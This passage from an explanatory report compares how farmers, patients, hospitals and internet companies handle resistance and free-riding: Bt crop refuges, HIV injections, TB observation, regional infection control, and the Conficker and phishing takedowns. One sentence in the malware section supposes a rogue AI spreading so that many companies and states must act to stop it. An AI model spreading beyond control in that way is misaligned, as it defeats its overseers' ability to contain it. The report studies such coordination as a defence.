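Many of the same farmers were also growing Bt corn against the European corn borer under a similar refuge rule, and their compliance was falling there too. Bt corn generally delivers a high dose of toxin to this pest. Around 2011, after 15 seasons of Bt corn, corn borer numbers in Illinois were at historic lows. Resistance that reduced the corn's protection against the borer first appeared in Canada in 2018, 22 years after Bt corn went on sale, whereas rootworm resistance took six years. The two insects differ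 in other ways, such as how far they move, but the contrast suggests that the dose mattered more than compliance.

Rootworm resistance spread quickly once it appeared. According to Gassmann, researchers also found it in Illinois, Minnesota, Nebraska and North Dakota, and it probably arose independently in several places. Rootworms that resisted Cry3Bb1 also resisted two similar toxins. Resistance to the fourth toxin, Cry34/35Ab1, appeared in fields sampled in 2013. Rootworms from two damaged Iowa fields sampled in 2017 resisted all four toxins, and larvae from one field did as well on Cry34/35Ab1 corn as on ordinary corn.

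*Effects of field history on resistance to Bt maize* (2018) reports resistance to Cry3Bb1 in every rootworm population tested from Iowa fields, whatever the farmer had grown there. By then, farmers who followed the rules on their own land could still have resistant rootworms. The insects still cost American growers about $2 billion a year in lost yield and control measures, according to *Corn rootworm (Coleoptera: Chrysomelidae) emergence patterns* (2026).

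### Was the rule itself too weak?

Before farmers planted rootworm corn commercially, some of EPA's scientific advisers thought a 20% refuge was too small for it. In October 2002 an advisory board recommended that farmers plant as much non-Bt corn as Bt corn. EPA approved the crop the following February with a 20% refuge instead. A *Nature* news story describes the dispute and is available on GMWatch (2003), a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops.

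The agency's reasons were partly economic and practical, according to a *Nature Biotechnology* story. Monsanto, which developed the corn, argued that a 50% refuge would discourage growers by cancelling the benefit of using less insecticide, and that more growers would comply if the refuge was the same size for both kinds of Bt corn. Some of the advisers replied that there was too little evidence for anything but the most cautious rule, because the new corn killed only about half of the insects exposed to it.

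Monsanto was right that a strict rule can backfire if few people follow it, but compliance would have had to fall a long way. If 75% of growers follow a 20% rule and the rest plant no refuge, the average refuge is 15%. A 50% rule would produce the same average if only 30% of growers followed it. The average is a crude measure, though, because the insect moves so little that a large refuge on one farm does little to slow resistance on the next. The larger refuge might also have led many farmers not to buy Bt corn, which would have reduced both selection for resistance and the benefits of the crop.

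The calculation gives a rough idea of how much the rule mattered compared with compliance. Suppose that 5% of gene copies are resistant at the start, which is the bottom of the range Gassmann cites, and that 30% of hybrids survive on Bt plants. Rootworms have one generation a year, so resistant copies become the majority after two years with a 2% refuge, four years with a 20% refuge and ten years with a 50% refuge. Full compliance with EPA's 20% rule would have delayed this by two years compared with almost no refuge, and full compliance with the advisers' 50% rule would have added another six.

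These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the 30%. Some fully susceptible rootworms survive on Bt corn, which would slow resistance, and the insects tend to mate close to where they hatch, which would speed it up. But in this example, the weakness of the rule speeds up resistance more than farmers' failure to follow it does.

EPA later allowed even smaller refuges for corn with two toxins against rootworms. By 2012 the minimum was 5%, compared with 20% for corn with Cry3Bb1 alone. That June, ISAAA's *Scientists Call for Increase in Refuge Percentage* (2012) reported that the entomologists Bruce Tabashnik and Fred Gould wanted larger refuges because the crops did not deliver a high dose and rootworms had already become resistant.

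Two toxins can justify a smaller refuge if each kills the insects that survive the other, as with drug combinations for HIV. But Gassmann notes that some rootworms already resisted Cry3Bb1 before companies released corn that combined it with Cry34/35Ab1. Where those rootworms lived, Cry34/35Ab1 was almost the only effective toxin. A farmer there could plant the required 5% refuge and still lack a second fully effective toxin.

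### Pink bollworm in India, China and Arizona

The pink bollworm, a caterpillar that feeds mainly on cotton, provides better evidence that refuges themselves matter. India approved Bt cotton with the toxin Cry1Ac in 2002 and required refuges, but did not make seed companies check whether farmers planted them. Approved seed came with a separate bag of refuge seed, but much Bt cotton seed came from unauthorised sellers who supplied none. According to Carrière and colleagues, most growers did not plant refuges, and researchers first observed pink bollworm resistance in Gujarat in 2009.

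Carrière and colleagues plausibly attribute the rapid resistance to low compliance, but other features of Indian cotton growing may also have contributed. More than 7 million growers, many of them poor, planted the crop in widely varying conditions. Growers also kept using unauthorised varieties after companies switched to cotton with two toxins, and this can weaken the protection from the second toxin.

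China did not require refuges, so farmers who planted none broke no rule. The country introduced Cry1Ac cotton in 2000, and *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China* (2012) describes growing resistance. From 2009, many growers switched to cheaper seed from the second generation of Bt hybrids. A hybrid plant has one copy of the Bt gene, so when it pollinates itself, a quarter of its seeds inherit none. Farmers who sowed this seed therefore planted a 25% refuge scattered through their fields, whether or not they meant to.

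Pink bollworm resistance then declined. Other things may also have changed at the same time, since the change in seed was not an experiment. But farmers chose the seed to save money, so the decline is unlikely to have come from them managing pests more carefully in general. Together with the results for cotton bollworm in northern China, this is some of the best evidence that more non-Bt plants can limit resistance.

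A larger refuge can reduce resistance, not just slow its growth, if resistant insects do worse than susceptible ones on ordinary plants. Resistance genes then become less common with each generation in the refuge. Where resistance does the insect little harm, as seems to be the case in many rootworms, a refuge can do much less to reverse it.

In Arizona, the pink bollworm stayed susceptible to Bt cotton for years, until a programme that included releases of sterile moths eradicated it. Arizona and India had very different results with the same insect, but they also differed in many ways besides refuges, including farm size and seed supply.

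### What other countries' results add

Bt crops have also failed in several other countries. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (2023) counts at least 26 cases of "practical resistance" in 11 pest species across seven countries. Practical resistance is resistance that makes a Bt crop less effective in the field. In its *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report* on Bt corn, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that low compliance contributed to several cases in caterpillars. It said only that too few refuges "might" have contributed to the corn borer's resistance in Canada.

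Carrière and colleagues compared how several countries managed resistance and showed that refuges can be scarce either because farmers broke the rules or because the country had none.

| Country and crop | Refuge rule | What growers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, cotton | Mandatory, but nobody had to check | Most planted no refuge | Rapid resistance in pink bollworm |
| China, cotton | None | Many later sowed seed that was one-quarter non-Bt | Pink bollworm resistance rose, then declined |
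| Brazil, corn | Voluntary | Perhaps as few as 20% followed the advice | Resistance in fall armyworm, with severe losses |
| South Africa, corn | Refuge planting expected | Few planted refuges | Rapid resistance in a stem borer |
| Australia, cotton | Mandatory, with audits | Adoption was very successful | Effective resistance management |

Australia is the most encouraging case, but it cannot show how much difference refuges made on their own, because they were only one part of the plan. Growers also had to follow rules on planting dates and destroy remaining pests at the end of the season. Cotton was the country's only Bt crop, so the insects did not meet similar toxins in corn or soybeans. Australia also replaced single-toxin cotton with two-toxin cotton within one year, and later switched to three-toxin cotton just as quickly. In the United States, single-toxin and two-toxin corn grew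 side by side for several seasons, which gave insects a chance to become resistant to one toxin at a time.

A farmer can also comply with the rules without planting a refuge. In a 2021 survey in Spain, 97.6% of Bt corn growers were compliant, including 8.4% who had no refuge because they grew less than five hectares of Bt corn. The European Food Safety Authority considers refuges necessary even for small fields if together they cover more than five hectares, because insects move between them.

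In most of the American Cotton Belt, the EPA stopped requiring refuges of non-Bt cotton after studies found that other plants supplied enough susceptible moths. But in some of these areas the corn earworm, one of the pests that Bt cotton targets, feeds on Bt cotton and on Bt corn that makes similar toxins. That corn therefore selects for resistance when it might have served as a refuge, even if every cotton grower follows the rules.

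## Why do people break these rules, and what has closed the gap?

People break resistance-management rules for four main reasons. Some free-ride, leaving the work to others while sharing the benefit. Others cannot do what the rule requires, misunderstand it, or never receive the drugs or seed they need. The remedies differ because a penalty can deter a free-rider but does nothing for a patient whose clinic has run out of tablets. In a recent randomised trial, monthly injections helped HIV patients who struggled with daily tablets, and hospitals have reduced resistant bacteria by acting together across whole regions. Most remedies also create new weaknesses.

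### Free-riding among farmers

A farmer who plants a refuge pays for it alone but shares the benefit with the neighbours. Suppose 50 farmers share a population of insects and a refuge costs its farmer $300 a year. If each refuge delays resistance enough to be worth $5,000, shared equally among the 50, each farmer gains $100 from every refuge in the area, including their own.

| One farmer's yearly result | No neighbour plants a refuge | 25 neighbours do | All 49 neighbours do |
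|---|---|---|---|
| Plants a refuge | −$200 | $2,300 | $4,700 |
| Skips the refuge | $0 | $2,500 | $4,900 |

A farmer who skips the refuge saves $300 and loses only $100 as a result, so skipping leaves the farmer $200 better off whatever the neighbours do. But if all 50 farmers skip it, each saves $300 and loses $5,000.

The temptation to skip planting a refuge depends on how many farmers share the benefit. If there were only ten, each would gain $500 from their own refuge, so even a selfish farmer would profit from planting one. In this example, skipping becomes profitable once there are more than 16 farmers.

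Free-riding probably doesn't fully explain why growers break refuge rules. Most rootworm beetles stay close to where they emerge, so a rootworm refuge should mainly benefit the farmer who plants it. Yet in the companies' 2008 surveys, growers complied less with the rootworm rule than with the corn borer rule, perhaps because the rootworm rule required the refuge to be closer.

*Insect Resistance Management Plans* (Alexander, 2006) surveyed Indiana farmers with at least 200 acres of corn about refuges. About 61% of those who answered by post agreed that refuges would help keep rootworm corn effective. But only 30% said they would still plant one if nobody required it, while 32% said they would not and the rest were undecided. The response rate was 24%, and the farmers who replied may have favoured refuges more than the rest.

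Alexander also held focus groups with 18 farmers. Some thought a farmer who planted a refuge voluntarily would be at a disadvantage against neighbours who did not. One had seen Bt corn yield 20 bushels an acre more than ordinary corn in one year. The farmer said that if the gain were that large every year, growers would be tempted to plant only Bt corn and use their neighbours' crops as the refuge.

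### Why patients are different

A patient who misses HIV tablets bears much of the harm. Suppose skipping them saves the patient $300 worth of trouble but causes $5,000 of harm, $4,000 of it to the patient. A selfish patient would then have a reason to take the tablets.

*Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* warns against applying the idea of free-riding to all medical care. It classifies the effectiveness of antimicrobial drugs as a common-pool resource, but many clinical services mainly benefit the person who receives them.

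Over-prescribing antibiotics is closer to the farmers' problem. *On the Importance of Incentives in Hospital Infection Control Spending* (Laxminarayan, Smith and colleagues, 2005) explains that an unnecessary prescription reassures the patient and protects the doctor from legal risk. Much of the harm falls on other people, for whom the drug is more likely to fail later. Like a farmer who skips a refuge, the doctor and patient overuse the countermeasure.

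### Hospitals that share patients

Hospitals can also free-ride on one another. A patient who picks up resistant bacteria during a stay of a few days may carry them for years and go to a different hospital next time. The first hospital pays for the handwashing, gloves and isolation that can prevent this, but the next hospital gets part of the benefit.

*Strategic interactions in multi-institutional epidemics of antibiotic resistance* (Smith, Levin and Laxminarayan, 2005) combines a model of how bacteria spread with a model of how hospitals decide what to spend. In the combined model, each hospital chooses the spending that is best for itself, given what the others spend. The more hospitals share patients, the less each one spends.

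Suppose that $1 of infection control prevents $3 of later treatment costs, and that a patient is equally likely to return to any hospital in the area. The only hospital in an area would save the full $3. If there are six, the hospital that spends the dollar saves only 50 cents on average, so it has no financial reason to spend it, even though the six together would still save $3.

Free-riding hospitals cut back because other hospitals are doing a lot, but hospitals in the model can also give up because others have done too little. As more patients arrive already carrying resistant bacteria, a hospital's own precautions may achieve less. If the bacteria spread easily, the hospital's best response to these arrivals is to spend less, and beyond some point it can switch abruptly to doing nothing. If the bacteria spread poorly, its best response is to spend more.

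The model could explain why American hospitals responded weakly to resistance that was costing them money. Treating a resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* infection cost $1,700 to $5,100 more than treating an ordinary one, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, did not cover the difference. The model also predicts more resistance in cities, where many hospitals share patients. Laxminarayan and colleagues note that resistance is more common in urban hospitals, but acknowledge that crowding, poverty or an earlier start to the epidemic could also be the reason.

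### Inability, misunderstanding and failures of supply

Patients who want their treatment to work can still miss doses, and aidsmap's *Long-acting injectables can be a good option for people with adherence challenges* lists several reasons. Some people forget, or do not want to think about HIV every day. Others fear that a pill bottle will reveal their infection, or live where tablets are easily lost or stolen. Mental illness, drug use and lack of money also make daily treatment harder.

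Farmers' difficulties are more often about convenience. In Alexander's survey, farmers with experience of refuges said that planting one took about four extra minutes an acre in a neighbouring field and about ten around the edge of the Bt field. But some farmers in the focus groups had no suitable second field, and one had a single field of 900 acres. Alexander cites an earlier estimate that the extra labour for a refuge inside the field costs 30 cents an acre or less. That would pay for only a few minutes' work, so farmers may have overestimated the time. They may also have cared more about when the work came than how long it took, since they had to stop and change seed during the short planting season.

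Rules that are hard to understand make this worse. When Alexander's focus groups discussed having separate plans for corn borers and rootworms, one farmer said, "if you want noncompliance, you're going to get it." In a South Dakota survey that Alexander cites, 29% of respondents had mixed Bt and ordinary seed in at least one field, although the rules did not count this as a refuge at the time. Some may have thought they were complying.

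Growers in Minnesota and Wisconsin who knew the requirements were more likely to follow them. But 88% of growers in the industry's 2002 survey said they already knew there were requirements, so telling growers about them could not have closed much of the gap.

Farmers can also misread the signs of resistance. *Farmers' perspectives on resistance in western corn rootworm to CRW-Bt corn* (Andow, Wright and colleagues, 2017) reports telephone discussions with 20 farmers whose Bt corn had suffered unexpected rootworm damage. One farmer had blamed poor corn varieties for years of falling yields. When the corn fell over, two advisers blamed nematodes before a retired agronomist identified rootworm damage within five minutes. Most of the farmers noticed the damage too late to save that year's crop.

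Early reports would help other farmers, but the farmers in the discussions did not automatically see this as a reason to report. They were unsure whom to trust, expected reporting to take time, and felt ashamed that they might have done something wrong. Andow and colleagues concluded that university advisers should explain the wider benefits. Farmers also wanted credible advice in return, which would give them a personal reason to report.

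Supply failures, such as a clinic running out of tablets or cotton seed being sold without its bag of refuge seed, can look like any of the other causes. Educating or penalizing the patient or farmer would not supply the missing tablets or seed.

### Injections instead of tablets

Combining HIV drugs in a single tablet prevents patients from taking only some of them, but patients can still miss the whole dose. Long-acting injections go further by replacing about 30 or 60 daily decisions to take a pill with one appointment.

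The best evidence comes from the LATITUDE trial in the United States, reported in *Cabotegravir plus Rilpivirine for Persons with HIV and Adherence Challenges* (2026). The researchers enrolled 453 people who had detectable virus despite treatment or had dropped out of care. They first took tablets for up to 24 weeks, with help and financial rewards. The researchers then randomly assigned 306 people whose virus was suppressed to stay on tablets or switch to monthly injections of cabotegravir and rilpivirine. By week 48, treatment had failed or stopped in 22.8% of the injection group and 41.2% of the tablet group, a difference of 18.4 percentage points (98.4% confidence interval 4.3 to 32.4).

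In the CARES trial in Uganda, Kenya and South Africa, injections had no such advantage among people who were already doing well on tablets (Kityo, Mambule and colleagues, 2025, *Cabotegravir and rilpivirine for treatment of HIV infection in Africa*).

| | LATITUDE: people who had struggled with tablets | CARES: people doing well on tablets |
|---|---|---|
| People on injections / tablets | 152 / 154 | 255 / 257 |
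| Time between injections | One month | Eight weeks |
| Main result on injections | 22.8% failed or stopped treatment by week 48 | 97% had suppressed virus at week 96 |
| Main result on tablets | 41.2% failed or stopped treatment by week 48 | 97% had suppressed virus at week 96 |
| People who failed with new resistance, injections / tablets | 2 / 2 | 3 / 0 |

In CARES, the virus returned in four people on injections and in nobody on tablets. None of the four had received an injection more than a week late. Laboratory tests succeeded for three of them, and in all three the virus had new resistance to both injected drugs. In one, it was also highly resistant to dolutegravir. These are few cases, but they show that this two-drug combination can fail, with resistance, in patients who follow the schedule.

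Resistance may also be more likely when injections fail than when tablets do. According to aidsmap, an earlier analysis of LATITUDE found that the virus had returned in 7% of people on injections and 25% of those on tablets. With about 150 people in each group, that is roughly 10 failures on injections and 37 on tablets. Each group had two cases of resistance, which would be about one in five failures on injections and one in 19 on tablets. These counts are too small to establish a difference, and injections did not increase the total number of cases of resistance in this trial.

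Injected drugs create another risk because their levels decline slowly after the last injection, a period called the "tail". If a drug's level halves every six weeks and has to fall sixteenfold to pass through the mutant selection window, it stays in the window for 24 weeks. A tablet whose level halves every 12 hours would pass through the same range in two days. People who stop injections therefore need to start another treatment promptly, but many may have chosen injections because they could not keep taking tablets. In the earlier LATITUDE analysis, 21% of people on injections permanently stopped treatment. Any resistance that develops after a patient leaves care may go unrecorded.

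The result may be harder to reproduce in ordinary clinics. Hastie, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Acting Injectable HIV Treatment in Individuals with Adherence Challenges*, point out that LATITUDE paid its participants. The trial also randomised only people who had first suppressed the virus on tablets, which some patients cannot do. A San Francisco clinic gave injections, with intensive support, to 59 people who had detectable virus when they started. After 48 weeks, 81% of them had suppressed virus and were still receiving injections without long delays. There was no comparison group on tablets, but many of the 59 had unstable housing or used stimulants, and some had never suppressed the virus before.

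In a study of American insurance claims, ViiV Healthcare, which sells the injections, reports better long-term adherence with injections than with tablets (*Abstract Supplement HIV Glasgow*). The comparison may favour tablets, because a claim for an injection usually means that the patient received the drug, while a claim for tablets shows only that the patient collected them. But patients chose their treatment, and those who start injections may differ from the rest in ways that insurance records don't show.

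Injections make treatment more dependent on clinics, which must store the drugs and have staff available every month or two. A clinic closure can therefore interrupt treatment for everyone, including patients who would never miss an appointment. The current pair of drugs is also a poor choice where resistance to rilpivirine is common, as it is in some African countries.

### Refuge seed in the bag

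Seed companies removed the farmer's choice by mixing refuge seed into bags of Bt corn. In Alexander's survey, 36% of farmers said they would be very likely to choose such a product over a separate refuge. According to AgWeb's *Refuge on the Rise*, an industry survey found that the share of growers who planted only mixed seed rose from 18% in 2013 to 47% in 2014. Another 27% planted at least one mixed product.

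Mixed seed almost guarantees compliance where it satisfies the rule, but insects can move between the plants. One farmer in Alexander's focus groups worried that an insect starting on a refuge plant would eventually reach a Bt plant and die. A larva that feeds first on a Bt plant and then moves to a refuge plant may also take in less toxin, which would help insects with only one copy of a resistance gene survive.

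The model from the previous section shows how movement could weaken a mixed refuge. With a 20% refuge and 30% of hybrid insects surviving on Bt plants, resistance grows 2.2-fold in the first generation. If half of the insects on refuge plants move onto Bt plants, only 10% of all susceptible insects survive, compared with 37% of hybrids, so resistance grows 3.7-fold.

A separate refuge in which no insects wander produces the same 3.7-fold growth when it covers 10% of the corn. If growers who break the rule plant no refuge, a 20% rule averages 10% coverage when half of all growers comply. In this example, mixed seed is better only if fewer than half would plant a separate refuge. The comparison overstates the benefit of separate refuges for rootworms, because a refuge on one farm does little for a farm several miles away. Nobody has measured the rate of wandering assumed here, and a lower rate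 could change the result.

### Watching patients swallow their tablets

Observing TB patients in person made little difference to cure rates in randomised trials. Observers usually have weekends off, and Browne, Umlauf and colleagues (2019) note in *Wirelessly observed therapy compared to directly observed therapy* that American programmes watch patients at most five days a week. A patient who takes every weekday dose but none at weekends takes 71% of the doses. They also cite an estimate that the risk of creating multidrug-resistant TB is highest when patients take 40 to 80% of their doses.

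They also cite a laboratory experiment in which TB bacteria received moxifloxacin and rifampicin. The bacteria became resistant to moxifloxacin when they received the drugs five days a week, but not when they received them every day. Moxifloxacin's half-life was more than three times as long as rifampicin's, so it could act alone for part of each break. Moxifloxacin also makes the bacteria copy their DNA less accurately.

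Electronic observation can cover weekends. Browne and colleagues put a sensor about a millimetre across into TB tablets. Once swallowed, the sensor signals a patch on the patient's skin, which sends a record to a phone. Health workers contact the patient if a dose does not appear in the record. In tests with 77 patients who also had a human observer, the system detected 99.3% of observed doses.

The researchers then randomly assigned 61 patients to the sensor or to in-person observation. The sensor confirmed 93% of prescribed daily doses, and human observers confirmed 63%. Nearly all the difference came from weekends, holidays and days when doctors had paused treatment. On the remaining days the figures were 95.6% and 92.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients under in-person observation may have taken tablets at weekends without anyone recording it.

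All participants preferred the sensor, and fewer than 10% had side effects, mainly a rash or itching from the patch. But the trial compared confirmed doses, not cures or resistance, and included only people who had completed the first phase of treatment and could use a mobile device. Video calls need no special tablets. An earlier study cited by Browne and colleagues found that patients kept about as many video appointments as in-person ones. Both methods reduce travel and time off work, but neither helps a patient who has no tablets.

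### Inspecting farms and withholding seed

In 2011, seed companies began concentrating their inspections on growers whose purchases seemed to include too little refuge seed. This should find more violations per visit than choosing farms at random. A National Corn Growers Association news release carried by AgProud reports that most growers found breaking the rules in 2011 were following them in 2012. The share of surveyed growers who planted no refuge fell from 16% to below 10%.

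These results are encouraging, but they come from the industry and do not isolate the effect of inspections. The 2012 survey was the first to include mixed seed, which half the growers planted somewhere on their farms, so part of the fall may reflect the new seed or the change in the survey.

Farmers in Alexander's focus groups described losing access to Bt seed as a serious threat. But a company doesn't have to cut off a grower until after a second violation, so a farmer could skip the refuge until caught once, then comply and keep buying the seed.

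A fine for the first violation would have to be large if inspections were rare. In the example with 50 farmers, skipping the refuge is worth $200 a year. If a company inspected one farm in 20 each year, the fine would have to exceed $4,000 to make skipping unprofitable. Targeted inspections reduce the fine needed because they are more likely to catch a farmer who breaks the rule.

### Acting across a whole area

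Arizona's programme against the pink bollworm released sterile moths across a whole region, rather than relying only on each cotton grower to plant a refuge. A wild moth that mates with a sterile one produces few or no viable offspring, so the released moths can partly replace a refuge by mating with resistant survivors. The programme eradicated the pest, but it needed a steady supply of sterile moths, money to release them and cooperation across the region. Growers also used Bt cotton, so the result does not show what sterile moths could have done alone.

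Hospitals have tried regional action more often. In Siouxland, where Iowa, Nebraska and South Dakota meet, bacteria resistant to the antibiotic vancomycin spread to nearly half of the health-care facilities soon after they were detected in late 1996. Hospitals, long-term care facilities and health departments set up a joint task force, tested patients, isolated carriers, and improved hygiene and antibiotic use. Facilities also shared the names of carriers so they didn't have to test the same patients repeatedly. According to Laxminarayan and colleagues, this two-year effort eliminated the bacteria from every acute-care hospital in the region and greatly reduced them in long-term care facilities.

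The Netherlands reduced the resistant share of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections to below 0.5%, compared with 50% in some other places. Laxminarayan and colleagues estimated that this brought €6 million in benefits and cost €2.8 million. Much of the cost came from a few outbreaks that began with Dutch patients who had been in hospital abroad, so even a very successful national programme had to keep dealing with bacteria from other countries.

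Neither case had a proper comparison group, but a later project in Orange County, California, did. CIDRAP's *Regional decolonization effort linked to fewer infections, deaths from multidrug-resistant pathogens* reports that 35 hospitals and nursing facilities that shared many patients used antiseptic soap and nasal ointment for 25 months. The share of people carrying resistant bacteria fell from 63.9% to 49.9% in nursing homes, from 80% to 53.3% in long-term acute care hospitals, and from 64.1% to 55.4% among the hospital patients tested. Deaths among nursing home residents hospitalised with infections fell by 23.7% relative to homes that did not take part.

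The researchers did not assign facilities at random, so those that joined may have been better run or more motivated. About half of the people tested still carried resistant bacteria at the end. CDC also funded the project, so its results do not show that facilities would pay for such work themselves. In 2016, CDC had called for regional infection control instead of separate efforts by each hospital, according to One Health Trust's *Government subsidies could be key to containing hospital born infections* (2022).

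Public money can change a hospital's incentives without forcing it to take part. *Incentivizing hospital infection control* compares three ways of spending a limited budget and finds that, in its model, matching each dollar a hospital spends on infection control prevents more infections than paying a fixed sum or paying for each uninfected patient. A matching grant halves the price of additional infection control, whereas a hospital can accept a fixed sum and cut its own spending. But even a matching grant may be too small where many hospitals share patients. In the earlier example with six hospitals, each would pay 50 cents for every dollar of infection control and recover 50 cents, so it would only break even.

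## How well have internet companies and states acted together against malicious software?

Internet companies and national registries blocked nearly all the addresses that the author of Conficker, a malicious program of 2008 and 2009, could use to send it instructions. The few they missed still helped the author upgrade nearly a million infected computers, and millions more stayed infected. Fake bank websites have stayed online days longer than necessary because the companies hired to remove them did not share reports with each other. Other criminal networks have returned within weeks or months of losing their servers.

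A takedown is the removal of a malicious program, site or account from the machines or services that host it. Stopping a rogue AI might require many independent companies and states to act against one spreading target, and takedowns are the closest precedent for that.

### How Conficker received instructions

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a few weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group's review of the response, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009.

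The infected computers formed a botnet, a network that one person can control remotely. If a worm gets its instructions from a fixed address, defenders can find that address and block it. Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 addresses every day. Its author could calculate the same list, register any address on it and leave new instructions there. The worm accepted only instructions with the author's digital signature, so defenders could not use the addresses to make infected computers delete it.

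The first version, from November 2008, used addresses with five endings, such as .com and .org. The second, from December, used eight, including China's .cn. A registry controls each ending and can stop anyone from registering a particular address under it.

### Blocking the addresses

Researchers soon worked out how Conficker calculated the addresses, so they could register them before its author did. A company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 a day, at first with its own money (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). Others began to contribute, but participants recognised that the arrangement could not last.

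On 3 February 2009, researchers, registries and law enforcement met in Atlanta with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. The first version of Conficker used addresses with only five endings, run by three companies, so few parties had to agree. ICANN waived its fees, and the Chinese registry joined more readily than some had expected. When the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every address the worm could use for the next ten days.

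Four days later, a new version appeared that could receive updates without using the list. Another version, which most of the group called Conficker C and Microsoft called D, followed within weeks. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 addresses a day under 110 endings, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). Piscitello also gives 110, while The Rendon Group gives both 110 and 116. Most of the new endings belonged to individual countries. Computers with Conficker C could also pass updates directly to one another.

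To install the new version, the author still had to reach computers running the old ones. Some upgraded on 5 March. More upgraded after the group failed, mainly through human error, to register certain addresses later that month. The Rendon Group's review gives the number of failures as two in one passage and three in another. If there were 500 addresses to block each day from 12 February to 17 March, three failures would be fewer than one in 5,000. Nearly a million computers upgraded in all, though some may have done so by other routes.

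### Bringing in more than 100 countries

The group now had less than a month to reach more than 100 registries. ICANN sent each one a list of addresses to block, but some of its contact details were out of date. One registry thought ICANN was threatening it. A few said blocking the addresses would break national rules, and some wanted a court order first. Piscitello points out that when the list changes daily, waiting even a day for a court order can hold up the response.

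The great majority of registries cooperated. The Rendon Group reports that the Conficker Working Group blocked every address on 1 April. That is hard to reconcile with Piscitello's account of registries that refused to act without a court order.

Every country's participation mattered, but failing to block one address was less serious with Conficker C than with the older design. Each computer infected with Conficker C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 addresses, and Symantec, a security company, explains that each tried a different random set. One unblocked address would therefore reach about 1% of these computers in a day, whereas one address on the old list could reach every computer using that list.

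A country's refusal was much more serious. If the addresses were spread evenly, each of the 110 registries controlled about 455 of them. An author who registered 50 addresses in one uncooperative country would have reached about 40% of the computers that day, and one who registered all 455 would have reached 99%. Blocking the lists at the other 109 registries would therefore have done little to stop an author willing to pay for several hundred addresses.

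Conficker's author did not need the addresses. About a week after 1 April, computers infected with Conficker C passed one another an update that installed fake anti-virus software and a program for sending spam. Some members of the working group suspected that the enormous list of addresses had been a diversion.

### What the working group achieved

Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the working group had succeeded in keeping the botnet's owner from using it for a major attack. But the review relied on 15 members' accounts of their own work, and it acknowledges that the owner did not seem to have tried very hard. The publicity may have deterred the owner, or the owner may never have planned such an attack.

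Members were much more critical of the effort to clean infected computers, which one called an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, its first two versions were still on five to thirteen million computers. When the review came out, nobody had publicly identified the worm's author, despite Microsoft's $250,000 reward.

Blocking addresses suppressed Conficker without removing it, so the blocking had to continue every day, like HIV treatment. Most of the people doing it were volunteers with other jobs, and many burned out. Nearly all the national registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, but some later said they would stop blocking addresses for Conficker C.

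Most of the computers still infected had been missed. They ran the first two versions, and their owners had not repaired Windows or removed the worm. Conficker C, however, was a redesign, and SRI International, a research institute that analysed it, wrote that its longer list "may represent a direct retort" to the blocking. Symantec drew the same connection more definitely. The timing supports this explanation, although the author had been adapting the worm to researchers' countermeasures even before the group formed.

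The near-complete blocking probably gave the author a reason to redesign the worm, and the missed addresses let the author deliver the new version. But the new version did not last better on infected computers. The number of internet addresses showing Conficker C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, while infections with the older versions levelled off. One likely reason is that Conficker C spread mainly by upgrading existing infections, whereas the older versions kept infecting new computers.

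### Phishing sites that nobody reported to the right company

Phishing is the use of fake messages and websites to trick people into giving away passwords. Banks often hire specialist companies to get these sites taken down. The companies claimed to do this within hours, but Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University found that the average site stayed up for days.

Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, attributed this to the companies not sharing what they knew. They collected six months of reports from several sources, including two takedown companies, and monitored each site until it disappeared. Often one company knew about a fake site while the company responsible for removing it did not. Moore told Harvard Magazine, in *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, that the responsible company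 did not know about more than a third of the pages.

Phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and two days longer when it learned late, according to *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, the researchers' summary on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. Sites that a company misses might also be harder to remove for other reasons, but Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, found similar gaps when they compared sites on the same type of hosting. The phishing figures below concern attacks on one large online business in January 2008.

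| Type of site | Average time online |
|---|---|
| Phishing site on free web hosting, business knew of it | 4.3 hours |
| Phishing site on free web hosting, business did not know | 114.7 hours |
| Phishing site on a hacked computer, business knew of it | 3.5 hours |
| Phishing site on a hacked computer, business did not know | 103.8 hours |
| Site with images of child sexual abuse, 2007 | 719 hours |

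The last row gives the strongest reason to doubt that agreement between states produces fast action. The images in that row are illegal almost everywhere, yet the sites stayed up for an average of 30 days. When a site was abroad, the British hotline passed its report to the authorities or a partner hotline in that country, whereas banks and their contractors contacted the hosting company directly and repeatedly. Moore and Clayton concluded that the requester's motivation matters more than the law or the technical obstacles. But the two kinds of site also differed in other ways, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of all these differences.

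One of the two takedown companies had more reason than the other to share its list of phishing sites. Clayton and Moore (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”*, added up the time that fake sites stayed online over six months. Sharing would have cut the total for one company's banks by 58%, from 1,005,000 hours to 418,000, but for the other's by only 22%, from 78,000 to 61,000. A company that already finds most of the sites attacking its own clients gains little from a competitor's list, and sharing its own helps the competitor.

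An executive at Cyveillance, which finds such sites, objected that the work is expensive. He argued that the best companies would leave the market if they had to give their findings to weaker rivals, and that the banks would then be worse off. Clayton and Moore suggested a club whose members would share their findings and which would keep out new companies that contributed nothing. Anti-virus companies had shared samples of malicious programs since the early 1990s, although the executive thought the comparison was poor.

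The researchers estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. The figure is very rough because their model relied on visitor counts from about 30 sites and an outside estimate of $572 lost per victim. Light Blue Touchpaper (2009) reported that the companies were still refusing to share.

### A gang that designed its sites to survive

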